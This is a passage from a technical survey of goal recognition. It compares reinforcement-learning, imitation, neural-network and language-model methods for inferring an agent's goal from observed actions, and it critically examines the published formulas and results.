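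Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and η sets the size of the adjustment. All rewards are zero except the 100 for reaching the goal, so the learner cannot tell good actions from bad ones until it first reaches the goal by chance. After that, values spread backwards from the goal to earlier states. The learner acts at random at first and gradually shifts to the best action it knows.

A recogniser can work with tables that would make a mediocre agent, as long as the tables differ between goals. Amado and colleagues trained each table for 500 episodes, whether or not the values had settled. Training for 10,000 or 30,000 episodes changed the length of the resulting plans by only about 5%, sometimes for the worse. Starting the table from a planner's solution made no significant difference either.

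### Three ways to compare

GRAQL has three measures of how well observations match a table:

- MaxUtil adds up Q(s, a) over the observed steps. The goal with the highest total wins.
- The divergence measure turns each table into a policy π and adds up π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π_O(a | s)]. Here π_O is a policy built from the observations, which gives each observed action a probability of 1. The goal with the lowest total wins.
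- Divergence point finds the first observed action to which the goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less. The goal for which this happens latest wins.

The last two need a policy. Amado and colleagues call theirs a softmax, but the formula they print is a plain ratio, Q(s, a) / Σ Q(s, a′). A softmax uses exp(βQ) in place of Q, which widens the differences between actions. For B on the small grid, the ideal values from the first section are 72.9 for moving up and 59.0 for each sideways move. The ratio turns these into probabilities of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, even though moving sideways is clearly a mistake. A softmax with β = 0.1 gives the upward move a probability of 0.67.

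Scoring the two upward moves with fully trained tables, and allowing only moves that stay on the grid, gives these results:

| Goal | MaxUtil | Divergence as printed | Posterior from log-likelihood, ratio | Posterior from log-likelihood, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 124.7 | −0.723 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| B | 153.9 | −0.727 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| C | 124.7 | −0.723 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| D | 138.5 | −0.698 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

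MaxUtil ranks B first but puts D second, although D is the only goal that both moves lead away from. The logarithm of a softmax policy explains why:

log π(a | s) = βQ(s, a) − log Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

MaxUtil keeps the first term and drops the second, which reflects how good the available actions are overall. A goal therefore scores well simply because the agent is near it. If a cook walks past the fridge on the way to the sink, MaxUtil counts those steps in favour of goals at the fridge.

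The divergence measure has a different problem. Since π_O is 1 for every observed action, each term reduces to p log p, where p is the probability the goal's policy gives to that action. Lower scores are better, and this term is lowest when p is about 0.37. It is zero at p = 1 and approaches zero as p approaches 0, so an action with probability 1 scores no better than one with probability close to 0. After a single upward move on the grid, the measure ranks A and C very slightly above B, because their probability of 0.356 scores better than B's 0.382.

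Reversing the two policies would fix this. The reversed divergence, of π from π_O, is −log p for each observed action, and these values sum to the negative log-likelihood. The preprint and Amado and colleagues' published version both give the unreversed formula, while their workshop summary describes the measure only in words.

The mistake does less harm with the ratio policy than it would with a real softmax. When the four actions have similar values, most probabilities are around 0.25, and below 0.37 a higher probability does give a better score. That may be why the measure worked well in the tests, but the program may also use a different formula from the printed one. For anyone reusing the measure, the released code is safer to follow than the printed formula.

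Divergence point cannot separate the four goals on the grid. A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps, so its value is still 81% of the best move's. The ratio therefore never gives it a probability below about 0.21, which is too high to reach the threshold of 0.1. A table with little training would produce some lower probabilities, because actions that have never led to the goal still have a value of zero.

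### Results against the planner

Amado and colleagues tested the measures on block stacking, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and a grid called SkGrid. Each domain had ten problems, each with four candidate goals that they chose to be close together. They made seven versions of each problem, five with different levels of observability and two with wasted actions, for a total of 210. In the versions with wasted actions, the agent takes two bad actions at a random point and then needs two more to recover.

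Ties explain much of the gap in per-goal accuracy on block stacking with a tenth of the actions visible, where the three measures scored 0.90 to 0.93 and the 2010 planner method 0.44. The F-score penalises ties less severely. Averaged over all levels of observability, the F-scores were:

| Domain | Agent | MaxUtil | Divergence | Divergence point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Efficient | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
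| Hanoi | Efficient | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| SkGrid | Efficient | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Blocks | Wastes steps | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hanoi | Wastes steps | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| SkGrid | Wastes steps | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The learned tables did best on blocks and Hanoi. On SkGrid, the planner beat two of the three measures when the agent was efficient and all three when the agent wasted steps. The planner returned the true goal in 90% of the problems with wasted steps, compared with 70% for the divergence measure, though the planner still had ties. Divergence point returned an average of about two goals per problem on SkGrid, which fits its difficulty on the small grid.

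The divergence measure scored perfectly in every domain when given all of an efficient agent's actions. But in the blocks domain, with half the actions visible, its F-score fell from 1.00 to 0.40 when the agent wasted steps. Each score comes from only ten problems, so one different answer can shift recall by 0.1.

The comparison also favours GRAQL in one respect, because it receives states as well as actions, while the planner method receives only actions. In a maze, one observation of the agent's position can be as informative as many actions observed without positions. Amado and colleagues therefore tested a version of MaxUtil that receives only actions. For each action, it assumes the most favourable state in which that action would be the best choice. This version still beat the planner on every measure except recall in blocks and Hanoi, so the state information does not explain the advantage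 in those two domains.

On SkGrid, its precision was 0.23, about the same as picking one of the four goals at random. The small grid suggests that this is because an action seen without its location can fit several goals equally well. Whether the goal is A, B or C, the best place to move up is the cell just below it, where the move is worth 100, so seeing only "up" gives all three goals the same score.

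### From tables to continuous movement

A Q-table needs a separate entry for each pair of state and action. A wheeled robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so the designer would have to divide them into small steps, and 100 steps for each of three coordinates already gives a million states. A neural network avoids this by estimating values for states the agent has never visited from similar states it has visited.

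Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced GRAQL's tables with such a network and kept MaxUtil. Their simulated robot chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. One network, the actor, proposes the action. Two others, the critics, each estimate its value, and the method uses the lower estimate because learned values tend to be too high. The networks receive the goal's position as an input, so the same ones work for every goal, which matters when the list of goals changes.

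With five candidate goals and only 5% of the observations, evenly spaced, precision was 86% on a map without moving obstacles and 74% when random obstacles appeared. When the gaps came from sensor failures, which remove long stretches at once, precision on the map without moving obstacles fell to 58%. Observations spread over a journey evidently reveal more about the goal than the same number taken close together. The tests did not include a competing method.

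Fang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above about 60% under every kind of noise. Accuracy here is calculated per goal, so with five goals, a recogniser that always names one wrong goal scores exactly 60%. In the worst case, with strong Poisson noise and half the observations missing, accuracy was 0.60 and precision was 0.00, so the recogniser never found the true goal. With much weaker noise, precision was still 0.00 without obstacles but 0.81 with them. This may be an error in the data, because a recogniser should not need obstacles to work.

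### DRACO

Nageris and colleagues compare actions instead of values. Their method, DRACO (deep recognition using actor-critic optimisation), trains an actor and a critic for each goal, with a reward that increases as the agent gets closer to the goal. The recogniser then uses the actor, which outputs a probability distribution over actions. If the observations include only states, the recogniser can use the critic's estimate of how promising each state is.

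A continuous action such as "turn the joint at speed 0.5" almost never matches a predicted action exactly, so DRACO measures how far apart they are. It has two distances for this:

- The Wasserstein distance generally measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. DRACO uses a simple version, which draws one action from the policy and measures its distance from the observed action.
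- The Z-score is |a − μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations σ between the observed action a and the policy's mean μ.

DRACO averages the distance over the observed steps and gives higher probabilities to goals with smaller averages.

Suppose the recogniser observes a joint speed of 0.5. The policy for a red sphere has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the policy for a blue sphere has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The Z-score is 2 for red and 1 for blue, so it favours blue. The Wasserstein version favours red, with an expected distance of 0.10 compared with 0.58. Red is also the better answer according to the log-likelihood, since its policy makes the observed speed about 2.2 times as likely. For a normal distribution, the log-likelihood of one action is

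log π(a | s) = −z²/2 − log σ + constant

where z is the Z-score. DRACO's Z-score leaves out the log σ term, which penalises vague predictions. A policy that is unsure what to do can therefore look like a good match for almost anything.

The tests with a simulated robot arm fit this analysis. The Z-score did better than the Wasserstein distance only after about 150,000 training episodes because, as Nageris and colleagues explain, the standard deviations take longer to settle than the means. The Wasserstein distance was also better when the recogniser saw fewer than half of the actions or when the observations were noisy.

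With averaging, ten observations that all point to the red sphere also give it the same probability as one of them would, whereas with the log-likelihood its probability would rise with each observation. Averaging the distances ranks the goals in the same order as adding them up, but a robot that uses the average and waits until it is 80% sure of the goal might never reach that threshold.

### Images and a robot arm

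On a small navigation grid, DRACO received only an image of the scene, GRAQL the agent's coordinates and direction, and the planner a full description of the domain. In these tests, DRACO used a KL divergence instead of the two new distances. When at least half the actions were visible, all three methods identified every goal correctly.

At 10% observability, the results depended on the map. In the open world with two goals, DRACO was right every time, while the planner always rated the two goals equally. In the world with lava, the planner always included the true goal in its answer and had a precision of 77%, while DRACO's recall and precision were both 60%. Nageris and colleagues conclude that DRACO dominates both rivals at low observability, but the lava results contradict this. At 30% observability in the lava world, the planner was right in every problem and DRACO in 90% of them.

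DRACO's success in the open world may depend partly on its learned policies favouring the same routes as the observed agents. When several routes are equally short, learned policies often settle on one. The observed agents were also trained by reinforcement learning, though with a different algorithm. If both algorithms settled on the same routes, DRACO could distinguish goals that a planner could not. It would lose this advantage with an agent that favoured other routes.

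DRACO was also more confident in its answers, averaging 71%, compared with 9% for GRAQL and 13% for the planner. In the lava world, though, it was more confident when it was less accurate. Its confidence was 81% when it was right in 60% of the problems, and 64% when it was right in 90%.

The robot arm makes a stronger case for neural networks. To run GRAQL on it, Nageris and colleagues divided the space into steps of 0.03 centimetres. DRACO recognised the goal more reliably overall, and its scores rose as it saw more of the movement, while GRAQL's hardly changed. Replacing up to a fifth of the observations with noisy ones barely affected DRACO. The average costs were also very different:

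| | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 MB | 3,190 MB | – |
| Training | 14 minutes | 1,108 minutes | None |
| Recognition | 0.12 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds |

Part of the difference in training time comes from hardware, since DRACO used a graphics processor and GRAQL did not. GRAQL's recognition time also excludes loading the tables into memory, which took about 3.4 minutes each. The planner needs no training, so if the recogniser has to solve only one problem, two seconds of planning is better than 14 minutes of learning.

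### Learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains the recogniser on how a reward-seeking agent would behave, but people often behave differently. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. The route to the store is equally short whether they go north or east first, but this person likes to walk through a park to the north. If they set off east, they are more likely to be going to work. A recogniser that assumes only efficient behaviour would rate the two destinations equally likely.

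GRAIL therefore learns each goal's policy from recordings of agents pursuing that goal. It can use any of three imitation methods:

- Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as training examples and learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It does not need a simulator.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy together with a second network that tries to distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. The policy improves by becoming harder to distinguish.
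- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works similarly, but also learns a reward function that would explain the recordings.

For each goal, GRAIL averages the squared differences between the observed actions and those the goal's policy predicts, then chooses the goal with the smallest average. If every policy has the same standard deviation, this ranks the goals in the same order as the log-likelihood. Unlike with the Z-score, a goal cannot score better just because its policy has a larger standard deviation.

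Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park example on a grid with two goals. Agents always went north first to reach one goal and east first to reach the other. When given between 20% and 40% of the route, all three versions of GRAIL had an F-score of 1.00, while GRAQL's was between 0.3 and 0.5. Imitation can therefore capture a habit that Q-values miss. But the test made this habit easy to learn, because the training and test routes followed the same rigid rule and the first move was enough to identify the goal. Someone who takes the park route only on sunny days would be harder to recognise, and a policy learned in summer could be wrong in winter.

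In a second test, the agent made pointless turns before every action, without changing its route. The table gives average F-scores for this agent and for an efficient one:

| Agent | Goals | Visible | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pointless turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
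| Pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Efficient | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Efficient | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Imitation helps most when the agent is inefficient and there are many goals. With six goals and 30% of the route visible, the pointless turns lowered GRAQL's score by 30 points but did not lower the score for cloning, whose training data included the same turns. With two goals, GRAQL did as well as cloning or better in most cases. It also scored higher than cloning in every test with an efficient agent. Scores for both methods varied between tasks, often with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

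On the robot arm, Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL with DRACO using four goals and only 2% of each movement. Cloning did best at every level of noise. The paper is inconsistent about movements without added noise. In the results section, all three versions of GRAIL beat DRACO, but the introduction describes GRAIL as level with reinforcement learning or slightly behind.

Cloning also trains quickly. On the grid, it learned from seven demonstrations per goal in about 5 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for GAIL, 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL. The arm required 150 demonstrations per goal. Scripts and trained agents produced all of these recordings, and collecting 150 from a person would take much longer than the training. Each recording must also be labelled with the agent's true goal, which is also a practical difficulty when a recogniser learns priors from past episodes. If an observed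 agent enters a part of the room where no demonstrator ever went, a cloned policy has no relevant examples to predict from.

### The price of fast recognition

All these learned recognisers need either a simulator to practise in or a supply of demonstrations, and GAIL and AIRL need both. A planner needs a written description of the domain, which may be hard to write for a robot arm but is easy to correct. If someone moves a wall, the modeller changes one line and reruns the planner, while policies trained on the old map may need retraining. Elhadad and colleagues did not test what happens when the environment changes.

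Existing software also supports some methods in more environments than others. Shamir and colleagues have released a library that includes several learned recognisers. Its page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, lists only grid worlds for GRAQL, but includes mazes, a parking task and the robot arm for DRACO.

GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL also train separately for each goal, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of goals. The test with 20 lettered towers would need 20 sets of training runs. If someone adds a twenty-first word to the list, a planner can consider it immediately, but these methods would first need another set of runs to learn how an agent builds it.

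## More possible goals than can be listed

Training separately for each goal becomes impractical when goals are combinations of facts. Suppose a goal in a kitchen can include any of 30 facts, such as "the eggs are fried" or "the table is set". There are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 possible goals if each consists of three facts, and more than a billion if a goal can contain any number of them.

At about 485 seconds of training per goal, 100 goals take 13.5 hours and 4,060 take almost 23 days. The cost-difference method needs no training, but with 4,060 goals it would need 8,120 planner runs for every recognition problem. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room has infinitely many possible destinations. Test problems mostly avoid this difficulty by using short lists of goals. In the benchmark that Shamir and colleagues released, each list has between three and nine goals.

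### When the true goal is not on the list

A shorter list is more likely to leave out the true goal, as with the birthday cake in the first section. When it does, the posteriors don't show that anything is missing.

Suppose the recogniser observes five moves, and the policies for three listed goals give those moves likelihoods of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001. With equal priors, the posteriors are 62.5%, 31% and 6%. They would be the same if every likelihood were a thousand times smaller, because only the ratios matter. A robot that uses only the posteriors would therefore clearly favour the first goal even if all three goals made the observed moves far less likely.

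One remedy is to add a hypothesis for "some unlisted goal". The designer doesn't know what that goal is, so a simple choice is to treat the agent's moves as random. With four possible moves, any sequence of five then has a likelihood of (1/4)⁵, or 0.00098. If all four hypotheses have the same prior, the posteriors become:

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Posterior without "unlisted" | Posterior with "unlisted" |
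|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0.001 | 62.5% | 39% |
| Second goal | 0.0005 | 31% | 19% |
| Third goal | 0.0001 | 6% | 4% |
| Unlisted goal | 0.00098 | – | 38% |

Under the favoured goal's policy, the observed moves typically had a probability of about 0.25 each, which is no better than guessing. Adding the extra hypothesis reveals this, but the result depends on the prior. If the unlisted goal has a prior probability of 10% instead of 25%, its posterior probability is only 17%.

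A more serious weakness is that agents with unlisted goals rarely move at random. On the small grid from the first section, suppose the agent is heading for an unlisted goal, the cell two above D. It moves up twice and then right twice. All four moves bring it closer to C, so an agent heading for C would make them with probability 1/16, compared with 1/256 for random moves. An agent heading for any of the other three goals would make them with probability zero. C therefore gets a posterior of 94%, even with the extra hypothesis. Similarly, someone baking a birthday cake cracks eggs and melts butter, which is far more likely for someone making breakfast than for someone acting at random.

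Elhadad and colleagues note that recognising goals outside a known list requires additional tools, such as novelty detection or goal discovery, which they leave to future work.

### Predicting facts instead of goals

A large number of goals may still be built from a small number of facts. Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, use this to avoid training for each goal. Their system, GRNet, has one neural network per domain, with one output for each fact. The kitchen with 4,060 goals would need only 30 outputs. The network works in four steps:

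1. It turns each observed action into a list of numbers, which it learns during training.
2. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network that carries information forward through a sequence, processes these lists in order.
3. An attention layer gives each action a weight and combines the LSTM's results into a single summary.
4. A final layer turns the summary into a number between 0 and 1 for each fact, which estimates how likely the fact is to be part of the goal.

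GRNet then scores each candidate goal by adding up the network's outputs for the facts in that goal. In one example, a domain with up to 22 blocks has 506 possible facts. In the observed actions, the agent picks up block C, puts it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is a tower with F on C and C on B, and the other has G on H and H on F. The network gives "C on B" an output of 1.000 and "F on C" an output of 0.017, so the first goal scores 1.017, compared with 0.003 for the second.

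The network therefore needs no further training for a new goal if it already has an output for each of the goal's facts. But adding up outputs favours goals with many facts. A goal with eight facts at 0.5 each scores 4, while one with four facts at 0.9 each scores 3.6. The goals in the block problems have between 4 and 16 facts, so this could matter whenever a list includes both short and long goals.

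To train the network, Chiari and colleagues generated random problems in each domain and had a planner find up to four plans for each. They kept between 30% and 70% of the actions in each plan, which gave them 55,000 labelled examples per domain. They then compared GRNet with Pereira and colleagues' landmark method on new problems, with half of the test plans coming from a second planner. The table shows how often each method found the true goal:

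| Domain | Landmarks, 30% visible | GRNet, 30% visible | Landmarks, 70% visible | GRNet, 70% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 39% | 53% | 76% | 83% |
| Depots | 46% | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Drivers and trucks | 44% | 61% | 80% | 84% |
| Logistics | 50% | 66% | 83% | 87% |
| Satellites | 69% | 72% | 90% | 94% |
| Air travel | 48% | 77% | 87% | 96% |

GRNet did better than the landmark method in every domain, especially with few actions visible, even though the scoring gave the landmark method full credit for ties that included the true goal. GRNet was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16 for the landmark method. Its results hardly changed when all the test plans came from one planner or the other, so it does not seem to rely on patterns specific to the planner that produced its training data.

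GRNet does need a lot of that data. In the satellite domain, training on a fifth of the examples gave an accuracy below 40%, whatever share of the actions was visible. Doubling the full set improved accuracy only slightly. GRNet needs no description of the initial state or of what the actions do, but the planner that generated the examples needed both. Without such a description, someone would have to collect and label tens of thousands of real episodes.

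GRNet's main limit is its fixed set of facts. If someone adds a twenty-third block, the network has no output for it. *ODGR* says GRNet adapts immediately to new lists of goals, but calls its reliance on listing every fact critical. In continuous space, the network would need infinitely many outputs to cover every fact of the form "the robot is at this exact point".

GRNet also still picks from a list of candidate goals, though in principle it could do without one. A goal's score is the sum of the outputs for its facts, so the three facts with the highest outputs form the highest-scoring of all 4,060 three-fact goals. But those facts might contradict each other, as "C is on the table" and "C is on B" do, and Chiari and colleagues did not test GRNet without a list.

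### Proposing goals and then checking them

People can guess what a friend is doing in the kitchen without going through a list of every possible dish. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, suggest that people first think of a few goals that fit what they have just seen, then discard those that make earlier actions look irrational. They turned this idea into a program for block words by extending the particle method from 2020, which tracks a set of weighted guesses. After each action, the program:

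1. proposes a few complete words from the partial words on the table, using statistics about which letters follow which in English;
2. simulates an agent building each proposed word, to find out how well the word explains all the actions so far;
3. updates the weights of the words it was already tracking;
4. draws a new set of the original size, favouring words with high weights.

If the agent puts I on top of N and K, for example, the program may propose "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, the letters still suggest "pink", but someone building that word would not have covered the P. The second step takes this into account and removes most of the weight from "pink".

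The program also divides each new word's weight by the probability of proposing it. Suppose "pink" and "drink" are equally plausible, but the program, using letter statistics, proposes "pink" four times as often. Each appearance of "pink" then gets a quarter of the weight of each appearance of "drink", so a word does not gain probability just because the program proposes it more often.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with 100 people, each of whom watched 8 of 16 animated scenarios. The participants could type as many guesses as they liked and remove them later. They knew only that the answer was an English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. The researchers measured how much the distributions of guesses overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1:

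| Compared with human guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.44 |
| Proposing and checking | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact Bayesian inference over every word | 0.31 |
| Proposing without checking | 0.30–0.32 |

The program matched human guesses best when it tracked only two words at a time. But the lead over the alternatives is small, and the researchers tuned the program to resemble those same guesses. They also excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never changed their guesses or never removed any. They took this as a failure to follow instructions, but the exclusion also removes the people who behaved least like a program that constantly discards bad guesses.

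The individual scenarios provide better evidence. In those designed like the "pink" example, both people and the full program were considerably more accurate than proposals alone, which suggests that people check their guesses against earlier actions. In others, the first few moves pointed to a wrong word. In one of these, both people and the program with two guesses held on to "atom" and "custom", while exact inference was less easily misled.

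Proposing goals can help the recogniser recover from a missing goal, because a word not proposed at one step may be proposed at the next. But the program still draws on an English dictionary, and a few hundred words are few enough to check one by one. This made it possible to compare the program with exact inference, but it also means that the experiment did not test an unlimited set of goals. In a kitchen, where there is no dictionary of dishes, the program would need another source of knowledge about which steps go together, as boiling water and making tea do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting this knowledge from language models.

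### Language models as a source of goals

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model generates the list of hypotheses and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each one. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.

In the main example, someone looking for lunch can see a Chinese restaurant but walks on to a room where they can see a Japanese restaurant. The Japanese restaurant is closed, so the person goes back and eats Chinese food. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. The combined method gave 48% probability to the best explanation, that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. When GPT-4o worked out the probabilities itself, it gave this explanation 12% if told to reason step by step and 1% if not.

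If the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the combined method gave that explanation a probability of only 0.3%. It gave 42% to three looser hypotheses, including one that the person chooses at random, so GPT-4o had in effect written its own version of the "unlisted goal" hypothesis.

Doing the arithmetic outside the language model helped smaller models in particular. Across seven models, the combined method's probabilities correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer at between 0.55 and 0.94, and GPT-4o had the highest correlation. On 300 questions about someone searching an apartment, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34% to 67.5%, compared with 74% for people. But the method never revises its list of hypotheses, so if GPT-4o leaves out the true goal at the start, it is never added. Gelpí and colleagues suggest replacing unlikely hypotheses as evidence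 arrives.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system that helps a person cook and revises its list of possible goals as the person works. The person might ask for "a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats. A language model suggests dishes that fit both the request and the actions, scores them, and adds or drops dishes after each step. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely dishes.

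BALI can also ask a question, such as whether the food should be warm or chilled. It does so when

H > C log n

where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of its probabilities for n dishes, and C is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and then falls. Since log n is the highest possible entropy for n dishes, the rule compares C with the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. With two dishes at 50% each, that share is 1. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.47. If C is 0.6, the robot asks in the first case but not in the second.

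Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions in which a cook made one of 30 recipes. In the open version, the robot did not know the recipes. In the closed version, it had the full list. The table shows how often its top guess was right, averaged over all the steps of a session, and how many unhelpful steps it took. All the systems in it except the last use small language models:

| Method | Open: top guess right | Open: unhelpful steps | Closed: top guess right | Closed: unhelpful steps |
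|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56% | 13.1 | 54% | 6.2 |
| Earlier method using dialogue only | 57% | 13.4 | 49% | 5.0 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 4.9 | 63% | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75% | 4.1 | 64% | 1.6 |
| BALI with questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 3.1 | – | – |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was right hardly more often than a language model's. But the true dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, and the robot took far fewer unhelpful steps. Asking an average of about two questions per session made the top guess considerably more accurate.

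Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. When the robot asked questions, its top guess was right more often without the list of recipes than with it, although a correct list should not make its guesses worse. Ghose and colleagues also report that its last wrong guess in the open version came only 6–7% of the way through a session. That would make its top guess right at least 93% of the time, not 75% or 79%, so the timing may refer to the top three guesses. The simulated cooks never made mistakes. The researchers tried the system with real people only three times, and it needed 12 to 14 seconds per step.

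*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents goals as Python programs rather than short phrases. These programs can specify subgoals, the order of steps and exact positions. The method then tests each program by inverting a robot planner, much as the block-word method tests each proposed word.

### Language models against a landmark method

When a list is available, a language model can also act as the recogniser. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models a formal description of the domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. Each model had to assign probabilities to the goals and return those that tied for first place, without any training on the task. The problems came from four domains: blocks, campus, drivers and trucks, and robots moving containers at a dock. The table compares the models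 with Pereira and colleagues' landmark method, using averages over all the problems:

| Recogniser | 10% visible: true goal returned | 10%: goals returned | 10%: precision | 100% visible: true goal returned | 100%: goals returned | 100%: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 1.3 | 39% | 99% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 4.9 | 28% | 97% | 1.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 4.6 | 15% | 79% | 1.3 | 66% |
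| GPT-4o | 44% | 4.1 | 16% | 45% | 1.8 | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 0.1 | 3% | 25% | 0.3 | 24% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights, found the true goal more often than the landmark method when few actions were visible, but only because it returned almost four times as many goals. Its precision was lower. When every action was visible, it matched the landmark method. It took about 100 seconds per problem on the researchers' own hardware, while the landmark method took two or three seconds.

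GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, perhaps partly because it produced much more text. It generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did not reason before answering had to give them immediately. The test therefore compares different amounts of reasoning as well as different models.

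GPT-4o evidently used additional actions to discard wrong goals, but not to find true ones that it had missed. With more actions visible, it returned 1.8 goals instead of 4.1, and its accuracy stayed at about 44%. If it had shortened its answers at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 19%. Gusmão and colleagues conclude from the unchanged accuracy that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge and fails to use additional evidence, which seems too strong.

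The prompt also did not mention that some actions might be missing. In a sequence with gaps, a block may appear on a tower without anyone having picked it up. Qwen sometimes called such a sequence impossible and refused to answer, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same probability for this reason. One extra sentence in the prompt might have prevented some of these failures. In many other cases Qwen returned nothing, so its scores are a poor measure of its ability to recognise goals.

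### How much a list helps

Two recent studies of video make it possible to compare how models perform with and without a list. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, recorded 348 people wearing camera glasses as they acted out short scripts. Someone might put one object in a recycling bin and then hold up another. The goal is for the glasses to look up whether the second object is recyclable. Models either chose the goal from four options or described it freely, and a language model scored the descriptions as relevant (1), borderline (0.5) or irrelevant (0):

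| Model | Four options | Free description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The two columns use different scales, because guessing among four options scores 0.25 on average and a borderline description earns half a point. But the drop is large for every model. The options also make differences between models harder to see, since the two best are practically equal when they choose from a list but five points apart when they write a description. People chose correctly 93% of the time even when the wrong options resembled the right one. In a check on the scoring, the language model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

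One model can write the missing list of possible goals and another can choose from it. Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, trained two versions of the video model Qwen3-VL to do this. When given five options, the choosing model answered 85% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78% for people. Without options, the two models together had to produce a free-form answer, and the researchers measured how many words it shared with the reference answer.

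On that measure, the pair scored 19.2 out of 100 on the test questions. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 13.2 after training to answer directly, but 19.8 without that training. The untrained model's answers were also closer in meaning to the reference answers, scoring 41 compared with 35 for the pair. Rahimi and colleagues describe the two-step method as a consistent improvement. The pair's answers shared more words with the reference answers than those of the trained models and a smaller untrained model, but on the test questions they were no closer in meaning than the trained models' answers. Shared words are a crude measure, because "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" have none in common. The results give no clear sign that writing a list first helps this model find goals that nobody has listed for it.

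## Candidate goals that change from one problem to the next

Even a short and complete list of candidate goals can go out of date. In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) describe a service robot that works out which dish from a recipe book a person is making. If someone adds a recipe to the book, GRAQL or DRACO would need more training before it could recognise the new dish.

The 2024 paper *ODGR* treats this as a problem in its own right, called online dynamic goal recognition. Its example is a visitor who chooses a town, then an attraction in that town, then an exhibit at the attraction. An app that guesses where the visitor is heading would need a list of towns, then a list of attractions, then a list of exhibits. The inputs arrive in this order:

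1. The domain T, which consists of the possible states and actions, arrives once.
2. A list of candidate goals, G¹, arrives.
3. One or more observation sequences follow, and for each of them the recogniser returns one goal from G¹.
4. A new list, G², replaces G¹. More observations follow, and the cycle repeats up to the last list, Gⁿ.

The lists may overlap. "Dynamic" means only that the list changes. Shamir and Mirsky state that the agent has one goal within each problem and keeps it. The visitor pursues several goals in a day, but each new list marks the start of a new problem. Goal switches, where the agent changes its goal without such a signal, are a different kind of problem.

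### Three time costs

Shamir and colleagues divide the work into domain learning, goal adaptation and inference. A new observation sequence requires only inference, a new list also requires adaptation, and a new domain requires all three. With n lists and m observation sequences per list, the total time is

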